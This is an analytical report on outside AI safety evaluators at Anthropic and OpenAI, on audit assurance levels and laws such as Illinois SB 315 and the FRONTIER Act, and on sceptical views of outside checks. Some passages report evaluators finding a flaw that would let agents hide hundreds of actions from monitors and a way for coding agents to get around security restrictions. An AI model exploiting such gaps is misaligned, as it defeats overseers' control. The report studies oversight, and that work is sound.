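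Anthropic keeps three kinds of information from the team: customer data, legally privileged communications, and details of its models' architecture (the design of their neural networks). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. The company says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Binding agreements cover the team's work, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see that work.

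Most companies would keep customer data and legal advice from a visitor. The exception for architecture is harder to judge. For example, a new design that let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people cannot read would directly affect whether monitoring works. Anthropic would decide whether the stakes justified telling METR about the design, and METR might not know to ask.

Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. METR is in the highest, and in October it was the only one there. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews. Those in the middle tier receive more information but not employee-level access. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture and has held early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

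Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four things that Anthropic thinks an evaluator of frontier models needs: expertise, independence from the company, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Members of the lowest tier lack the fourth, because they need Anthropic's approval before they publish.

Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed the arrangement but thought that six people could not audit a frontier developer. He pointed out that evaluators with an employee's access have as much to read as an employee does, so a small team could spend most of its time keeping up with the documents while also trying to design its own tests.

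A rough calculation shows when this matters most. Suppose the team can read 5% of the company's safety records and picks them at random. It has a 5% chance of seeing a problem that appears in only one record. If the problem has left traces in twenty, the chance of seeing at least one of them is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or about 64%.

A small team could therefore be fairly good at detecting a habit, such as routinely ignoring a certain kind of alarm, but bad at detecting a single decision by a few people. Staff who can tell the team where to look would improve its chances of finding either, which is one reason it matters so much whom evaluators may talk to.

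### The four assessors at OpenAI

On September 22, OpenAI published four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for them to follow, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before publication. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors.

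Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining the four claims about subversion described above. Apollo has not said when they will start. It can study selected released and unreleased models, including checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), as well as training data, code, and records of the models' reasoning and rewards. This access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

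METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR can sample checkpoints from the run, read records of the model's attempts and compare them with what OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR can set its own priorities within the run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the monitors. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

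Transluce has the shortest pilot and the most detailed published terms. From early December, its staff have six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also review selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and OpenAI's written arguments that its systems are safe.

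OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The prospect of publication gives OpenAI a reason to grant requests, at least those that readers would find reasonable.

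Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that mainly advises the developer is closer to a consultant than to an external check.

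### How the access at OpenAI compares with the pledge

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The other arrangements also let assessors see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She said none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an employee would see what colleagues were worried about. When Apollo is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Staff may already be wary of contacting Apollo, since two of the three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October believed they were dismissed because of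 their contact with evaluators.

In September, Apollo itself had set a higher standard, arguing that meaningful external testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted the narrower terms, calling them an ambitious first step towards broader rights. An evaluator that refused every imperfect offer would learn nothing, but a developer has less reason to offer broader rights if it knows evaluators will accept narrower ones.

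OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved group and seek formal statements from the company about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was opening some of its most sensitive research tools and models. OpenAI also presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord.

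This defence has some merit. Six weeks is enough to answer a narrow question, while a team with broad access and no particular question might produce very little. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors, pointed out that nobody had forced the company to admit them, and thought it plausible that the pilots satisfied the accord. But Altman had promised employee-level access without saying that it would depend on industry standards. Anthropic had faced the same lack of standards a month earlier and still granted much broader access. The lack of standards doesn't explain why assessors cannot read Slack, though it might explain why OpenAI did not know exactly how to proceed.

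Amodei hoped that competition would raise standards, and it partly did. His pledge moved OpenAI, which might otherwise have admitted nobody in November. But although OpenAI made the same promise, it gave evaluators only part of the access that Anthropic did. Critics could see this gap mostly because Apollo and Transluce published their terms.

### What admitted evaluators have found

The best evidence for negotiated access comes from an earlier and smaller exercise at OpenAI. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that stayed in the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported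 on October 22 that the researchers had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions.

Two people found these flaws in three weeks, and probably no one could have found them without access to the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The public received only a broad summary of a 61-page report. The exercise probably made OpenAI safer, but outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that the flaws were fixed.

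The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had less time. Mother Jones notes that the three investigators first had two days on site and returned twice, for six days in all. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than that of human researchers. Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The investigators still learned far more than any outsider had, but with more time on site they could have used people for more of the work.

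A company that admits evaluators voluntarily could also be choosing ones who will agree with it. METR's record at Anthropic is some evidence against this. An Anthropic report on the risks of using AI to automate research relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic still gave METR more access afterward than any other evaluator has. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that in late October METR questioned the method of a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low.

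It is too early to judge OpenAI's November pilots by their results. Apollo's four months would last until mid-March even if they had started on the day of the announcement. Transluce's six weeks will run into January 2027. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to follow that pilot early in the year with a fuller assessment and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. That follow-up will be a fair test of OpenAI's claim that access will deepen.

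### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Like a large bank, an AI developer understands its own risks better than any outside observer, and much of what it knows is confidential. If either takes too much risk, people who never agreed to take part may bear the losses. Examiners who stay for months at either institution learn how it normally works, so they are more likely to notice when something changes.

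Bank examiners are a poor comparison for METR because they have legal powers that METR lacks. In the United States, federal law lets examiners inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If they find unsafe practices, regulators can order the bank to change them, impose fines and remove executives. The bank cannot send the examiners away. Anthropic invited METR, decided which information to withhold, and has no legal duty to let it stay. METR can recommend changes but cannot order them.

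Anthropic could not end the arrangement quietly, and the likely embarrassment gives METR some protection. A company will put up with an awkward finding if expelling the evaluators would look worse, but it may expel them over a finding that threatens a product launch or the company itself, which is when they most need protection. A legal right of entry takes that decision away from the company.

The number of examiners differs too. Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. In Formosa Deportiva, critics of the voluntary approach compared letting AI companies write the rules for their own oversight to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis.

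METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, subject to limited redactions, whereas bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. Legal powers also help only if regulators use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the number at similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

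According to Clubic, Anthropic concedes that the parallel with banking is imperfect. Its chief executive, Amodei, also no longer relies on invitations alone. In November, he proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation. The other four were risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace for the frontier as a whole.

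## The case for terms set by law

A developer that chooses to admit evaluators also chooses what they see and how long they stay. People can want the law to set those terms without thinking that Anthropic or OpenAI is acting in bad faith. They worry more about which companies will volunteer. A company that has ignored its own safety rules has much more to lose by opening its records than one whose records are in order, so voluntary evaluations will tend to cover the developers that need them least.

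Economists who study disclosure argue that if honest companies open their records, the public should think worse of those that don't, until all but the very worst feel they have to disclose. But this works only if refusal has no innocent explanation, and AI developers have several. Suppose two of ten developers are hiding something serious, and both refuse to admit evaluators. If four of the eight honest developers also refuse, to protect trade secrets, then a developer that refuses has a 33% chance of hiding something, compared with 20% for developers overall. Few customers would leave over that difference. If the law required developers to admit evaluators, innocent reasons would no longer excuse a refusal.

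The possibility of losing access also affects evaluators who have it. METR and Redwood praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them after the Hugging Face attack, and they stood by their findings. But according to Reuters, they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. Evaluators with a legal right of access would have had much less reason to consider that risk.

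An auditor's refusal can also have more serious consequences when the law requires an audit. Wirecard survived for about two months after the critical report from KPMG, which it had hired voluntarily, but for only a week after EY refused to approve its annual accounts. EY's discovery about the missing money explains part of the difference. But Wirecard was also legally required to produce audited accounts, and its lenders could demand repayment of about €2 billion if it didn't. No AI developer yet needs an auditor's approval to stay in business.

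Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in a September letter asking the US Senate for mandatory, independent audits. The signatories welcomed the developers' recent promises but pointed out that the companies decide what such promises cover.

### What an audit should cover

Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed account of what a law could require. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep but secure access to the company's unpublished information.

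Their proposal has eight design principles:

1. Audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI.
2. Auditors examine the whole company, including the models it uses only internally.
3. Every audit states how much assurance it provides.
4. Access is deep enough to support the conclusions and secure enough to protect the company's secrets.
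5. Conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change.
6. Auditors are independent experts who disclose their financial ties.
7. Methods are rigorous enough for another auditor to repeat, but auditors can change the scope when something unexpected turns up.
8. Reports explain their scope, reasoning and conclusions clearly.

The second principle addresses what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor correctly assesses what she examined but draws the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, she might find the main chatbot well controlled but not examine an internal model with wider permissions. She might test a safeguard that the company relaxes the following week, or individually approve several components that become dangerous in combination. A company might also protect its public product well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that determine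 its behaviour) easy to steal. A thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor had tested.

A law that required only a test of each new model before release would invite all of these errors. It would also have missed the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Suppose a developer has a rule against releasing a model before its safety team approves it, and an auditor wants to know whether the developer follows the rule.

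An AAL-1 audit usually lasts a few weeks to a few months and focuses on one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. She also gets some internal documents and interviews a few key people. She can detect dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures in safeguards, and glaring contradictions between the company's policies and its documents. But she would mostly have to take the staff's word that they follow the release rule, and she could not detect deliberate concealment. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

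At AAL-2, the audit takes months and the auditor relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She sees samples of training and testing logs, records of the company's computing use, and past incidents, and she interviews staff in several departments. She repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model she examined is the one customers use. She could confirm that the company followed its rule for a particular release by comparing release checklists with records of the decision. The audit should expose sloppy practice and cherry-picked results. It could still miss a secret training run, because the auditor assumes her samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving her.

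An AAL-3 auditor stays for years, works with specialist subcontractors, and can examine any system, process or decision. She has full access to the models and can read internal communications about safety, so she sees release decisions as the company makes them. She can detect most concealment, and she can also detect undisclosed major training runs if the records of computing power are good enough. Someone other than the company pays her. She still has to assume that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

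At AAL-4, auditors assume that a well-resourced company is trying to deceive them. Several separately chosen teams make unannounced inspections, check records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and take hardware samples apart to look for tampering. They could find even fairly small hidden training runs, but not evasion by a method no expert had thought of. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an agreement between the United States and China might eventually need this level of proof.

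They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

METR's access at Anthropic seems to go beyond AAL-2 in some respects, but Anthropic can withhold details of its models' architecture, which an AAL-3 auditor could demand. A legislature acting now could therefore require audits that can catch carelessness, but not yet audits that reliably catch fraud. This weakens the case for law when applied to the companies that most worry its supporters.

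### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators have written down the terms they want. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI systems, produced AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. They cite it for the following conditions:

- The evaluator is independent of the developer, and its pay does not depend on what it finds.
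- It discloses possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.
- It decides what to measure, how to bring out the behaviour in question, and what counts as success or failure.
- A clear agreement sets out each side's rights and obligations and the permitted uses of the access.

The condition about methods prevents a developer from choosing an easy test and asking an outsider to confirm that the model passed.

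In September 2026, evaluators released a public letter that, according to Reuters, calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

Independent control of findings would be hard to reconcile with a contract, seen by Reuters, that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Broad access would go well beyond the lists of models and topics that OpenAI agreed with its assessors in November. Protection from retaliation addresses a risk that AEF-1's rule on pay does not, because a developer that neither sues a troublesome evaluator nor withholds its fee can still punish it by inviting a different one next time.

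A developer can decline to sign an agreement based on AEF-1, and more than 200 signatures do not oblige it to grant anything. The conditions would bind every developer only if legislators made them law, and so far legislators have adopted only some of them.

### The Illinois audit law

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations in total. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year.

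The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

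The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the act's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the audit methods and list conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer makes the redactions itself, on grounds that include trade secrets and security, and must explain each one as far as those grounds allow. State officials also receive the redacted report, and the act gives them no clear right to see the full version.

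The act does fairly well on access by the standards of the evaluators' letter, though the developer could dispute what is "reasonably necessary". It does less well on control of findings, because the developer makes the redactions. Its whistleblower clause protects certain employees but not auditors, and a developer may replace a critical auditor the following year.

A greater weakness of the audit is that the act does not define how much risk is too much. A developer must write and follow a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, such as setting risk thresholds and protecting model weights, and the auditor checks whether the developer has complied. A company could therefore comply faithfully with a framework that permits dangerous things.

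The penalties are small for companies of this size. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The lower figure is roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost, so the fine alone is unlikely to persuade a company to pay for a thorough one. The act does not list refusing documents to an auditor as a punishable violation, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the documents was not the audit the law required.

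### Europe, the other states and Congress

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the Illinois act very similar in scope and substance to the frontier AI laws of California and New York, except for its audit requirement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor.

Two California bills, in their 2025 versions, took other approaches. SB 813 let developers seek voluntary certification from private bodies approved by the state attorney general. Certified developers gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That is a real incentive, but a developer with much to hide could choose not to apply. AB 1405 required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would receive complaints about them, but it did not require any developer to hire one.

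European law deals with refusal more directly. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to a model, including its source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

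Routine outside testing in Europe depends on a separate Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for the most serious risks. They may skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search fails to find a qualified evaluator. Both exceptions are reasonable, but the developer runs the search and so has some influence over whether it succeeds.

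The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require two kinds of examination. A developer would need an annual compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, if over three years it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, an independent verification organisation would also assess whether their precautions were adequate. The Commerce Department would license these organisations after checking their methods and independence from the industry.

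This deals with the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which a company could pass simply by following a poor plan. But under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of mass death, and there is no accepted method for doing that.

The bill's rule on revoking licences is more practical. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report what they find. It could also lead cautious verifiers to list every conceivable problem, leaving readers to guess which matter.

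The table compares the rules with the White House Accord. Its entries on access and penalties under the federal proposal are based on the June discussion draft that the bill developed from, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described it.

| | Who is examined | Who appoints the examiner | What must be opened | What must be published | Maximum penalty |
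|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | A summary and the redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No audit duty | Nothing to an auditor | Safety framework and model reports | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
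| California SB 813 (2025) | Developers that volunteer | The developer, from approved bodies | What the body's approved plan requires | No full audit report | Loss of certification |
| California AB 1405 (2025) | Auditors, through enrolment | No rule | No new access | Details of enrolled auditors | None for developers |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The developer under the Code; the Commission for its own evaluations | Documents and model access on the Commission's request | Summaries where needed, under the Code | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
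| FRONTIER Act | Large developers, with further assessment of the largest | The developer for compliance audits; Commerce licenses verifiers | Records, staff and systems (June draft) | Safety framework, with redactions | $1 million per violation per day (June draft) |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None |

The one-page accord lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Reuters found nothing in it about how to conduct the evaluations. A signatory could therefore choose a friendly evaluator, give her a week with one model, and claim to have kept its word.

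The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. OpenAI supports the audits without endorsing the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The July text would have barred states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers. On November 19, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers from January. Unless Congress passes the bill before then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

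### Objections to mandatory audits

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims, but its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends them only "where appropriate". There are serious reasons not to go further, and the most pressing is probably the shortage of qualified auditors. Many people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them work for a developer or own shares in one. If Illinois, Congress and Europe all require audits at about the same time, less capable firms may take the work.

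Brundage and colleagues suggest that a large accounting or consulting firm could work with small specialist groups, with one lead auditor responsible for the result. Someone who recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task without leading the audit. Money should be less of an obstacle, since a $1 million audit would cost a company at the Illinois threshold about 0.2% of its annual revenue. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that donations are too unpredictable to support enough evaluators, and a legal mandate would at least give them a reason to train staff. The Illinois law allows only about eighteen months to create this profession.

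Auditing standards are also unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework rely on methods that do not yet exist. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but Brundage and colleagues say that nobody has agreed on criteria detailed enough for frontier AI. If a legislature wrote today's tests into law, auditors might have to keep using them after they stopped being useful.

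Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, replies that the FRONTIER Act licenses competing verifiers and lets them improve their methods. The Commerce Department could also revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. Nine countries and the EU have also started to develop shared good practice for outside evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

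Much of what evaluators want doesn't depend on better tests. A law can forbid a developer from dismissing an auditor over her findings, or require it to hand over incident records, before anyone agrees on how to measure deception in a model. But the law can still fall behind. The FRONTIER Act, for example, lets the Commerce Department raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods allowed developers to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

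Mandatory audits can also turn into box-ticking, where the auditor confirms only that the expected documents exist and the public learns only that the auditor signed off. The Illinois audit is vulnerable to this because it tests compliance with the company's own framework. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to follow unexpected leads, and think they should draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds information without a good reason. They also want a separate body to inspect the auditors' work, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for auditors of listed American companies. Illinois created no such body, so nobody has the specific job of checking the quality of its audits.

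The hardest objection is that governments also have reasons to prevent scrutiny. BaFin, the German regulator, pursued the reporters who doubted Wirecard. An American administration that wanted AI developers to move quickly could license lenient verifiers or threaten the licences of strict ones. The current administration has already issued an executive order, in December 2025, that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The government also buys AI, and both the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act exclude risks from its lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so an auditor might have no duty to examine a dangerous military use.

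Supporters of legislation can answer that more than one government can set rules. If federal law sets a minimum and leaves stricter state laws alone, as Trahan now proposes, a weak regulator in Washington cannot prevent a thorough audit in Illinois. European officials can demand access even if American ones lose interest. None of this helps if the laws require evaluators to get a licence before publishing anything. The FRONTIER Act would license those who carry out its required assessments, a much narrower power, and reporters and uninvited researchers would still need no one's permission.

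## The case that outside checks are captured or ignored

Defenders of the press, of negotiated access and of legal mandates disagree about how outsiders should get into a position to check a powerful organisation. Sceptics think the route matters less than it seems, because they expect outsiders who take any of them to go easy on the organisation, examine its paperwork instead of its conduct, or publish findings that change nothing. People who defend official discretion worry instead that outsiders will make mistakes and other people will suffer for them.

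A sceptic can dismiss almost any success of outside checks as an exception, so each of these arguments is more convincing if its supporters can name evidence that would count against it.

### Reporters who depend on officials

Even a newspaper that needs no licence to publish needs money and a supply of news, and Herman and Chomsky (1988) argued in *Manufacturing Consent* that it gets both from the powerful. Their "propaganda model" of the American media describes five filters on the news: the wealth and ownership of media companies, advertising, reliance on official and business sources, "flak" (complaints, lawsuits and threats), and anticommunism. Anticommunism belongs to the Cold War, but Herman (2000) maintained that the model as a whole was still relevant, and perhaps increasingly so.

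The ownership filter challenges the view that a press without licences is a free one. In the early nineteenth century the British government tried to suppress working-class newspapers with libel laws, security bonds and special taxes, and failed. It then repealed the taxes, but nobody founded a new local working-class daily for the rest of the century because publishing had become too expensive. A national weekly cost less than £1,000 to set up in 1837, while a new London daily cost about £50,000 in 1867. Herman and Chomsky followed the historians James Curran and Jean Seaton in concluding that the market had suppressed these newspapers where the government had failed.

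The argument about sources applies even to a paper with an honest owner. Editors have to fill the paper every day and cannot post reporters everywhere, so they send them to places that produce news on schedule, such as the White House and the Pentagon. Officials there lower the cost of reporting by handing out advance copies of speeches and timing press conferences to suit deadlines. Reporters can print an official's claim with little checking, whereas a critic's claim may need weeks of research. They will also need the same official again, which makes it hard to accuse him of lying. None of this requires corruption, and Herman and Chomsky thought that journalists often acted with complete integrity.

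Critics of officials can rarely match the volume of publicity that officials produce. Around 1980, the US Air Force counted 45,000 news releases and 3,200 news conferences of its own. Herman and Chomsky calculated that this was 150 times as many releases and 94 times as many conferences as the combined total for two of the largest nonprofits that regularly challenged the Pentagon.

The *New York Times*'s coverage of Iraq before the 2003 invasion fits this account closely. On September 8, 2002, its lead story reported that Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The claim came from the administration, but publication gave it the newspaper's authority. Michael Massing recounts in *The New York Review of Books* that Vice President Dick Cheney and three other senior officials discussed it on television that same morning,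 and that Cheney remarked that the information was now public.

David Albright, a physicist and former weapons inspector, then told Judith Miller, one of the two reporters, that many centrifuge experts doubted the claim. A second story, published five days after the first, mentioned the debate in its sixth paragraph and quoted an official who called it "a footnote, not a split".

In May 2004 the editors of the New York Times published a note about their Iraq coverage, *The Times and Iraq*. They had reviewed hundreds of articles and were proud of much of the work. But many of the problematic stories relied on Iraqi exiles who wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown, and American officials who favoured intervention had eagerly confirmed what the exiles said. A reporter who heard a claim from both might have thought she had two sources, when the official had just believed the exile. Articles that questioned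 the original claims tended to appear deep inside the paper, if at all.

Dependence on sources may explain some of this. A senior editor told Massing that some reporters had relied so heavily on the exile leader Ahmed Chalabi that they were not going to write too critically about him. The administration also rewarded friendly reporters with leaks and seats on official flights, and froze out others. But the paper's public editor, who represents its readers, blamed the newsroom's appetite for scoops and front-page bylines as well as its indulgence of sources (*Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, 2004). That appetite would tempt even a reporter with no source to protect. Howell Raines, who ran the paper at the time, denied that editors had rushed stories into print for the sake of scoops (Getlin, *Former Editor Rejects Thrust of N.Y. Times Note*, 2004).

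Miller defended her reporting by saying that her job was to tell readers what the government thought about Iraq's arsenal, not to assess its information. In saying so, she conceded most of what the sceptics claim, because a newspaper that only passes on what the government thinks cannot be much of a check on it.

The best reply is the reporting of Knight Ridder, whose Washington bureau served 31 newspapers. Its reporters also depended on officials, but on less senior ones. From the late summer of 2002 they talked to career officers, analysts and diplomats, who knew the intelligence in more detail than their superiors did and thought the administration was exaggerating it. In October the bureau reported these misgivings at length. Reporters shut out by senior officials can still talk to people lower in the government.

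Herman and Chomsky could answer that the reporters with the least to lose did the best work but had the least influence, since Knight Ridder had no newspaper in Washington or New York and its stories got little national attention. That is a fair answer, although it changes the complaint from what reporters will publish to who reads them.

One tough story cannot refute this argument, because Herman and Chomsky accept that the media sometimes expose wrongdoing and say only that the criticism stays limited. Comparing more and less dependent checkers would test it better. If dependence keeps checkers quiet, those who most need an organisation's goodwill should be mildest when it has most at stake. METR and Redwood admitted that they worried about deterring future invitations, which suggests that AI evaluators feel the same pressure. The argument would be much weaker if evaluators whom a developer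 could send away reported failures as serious as those found by outsiders who don't depend on it, did so before a launch that the findings might delay, and carried on after the developer objected.

### Audits that only reassure

From the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread beyond company accounts into medicine, teaching and the environment. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, traced this growth to political demands for accountability and described much of what resulted as ritual.

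An auditor cannot watch every surgeon, so she examines the system meant to control them: written procedures, signatures and records of meetings. The hospital learns to produce good records. Sometimes a separate office keeps the auditor happy while everyone else works as before. In other cases the work changes to suit the records, as when a teacher writes lesson plans for the inspector instead of the pupils. In both cases the auditor can honestly report that controls are in place. If a scandal later shows that the controls did not work, politicians usually call for more auditing.

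Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, found similar problems in the auditing of algorithms. They thought audits would not make companies accountable while the word "audit" was ambiguous and the standards were inadequate. A company can say its system passed an audit whether outsiders spent months attacking it or its own staff filled in a form. According to HCLTech's summary of their findings, poor audits are at best meaningless and at worst distract from harm or even excuse it.

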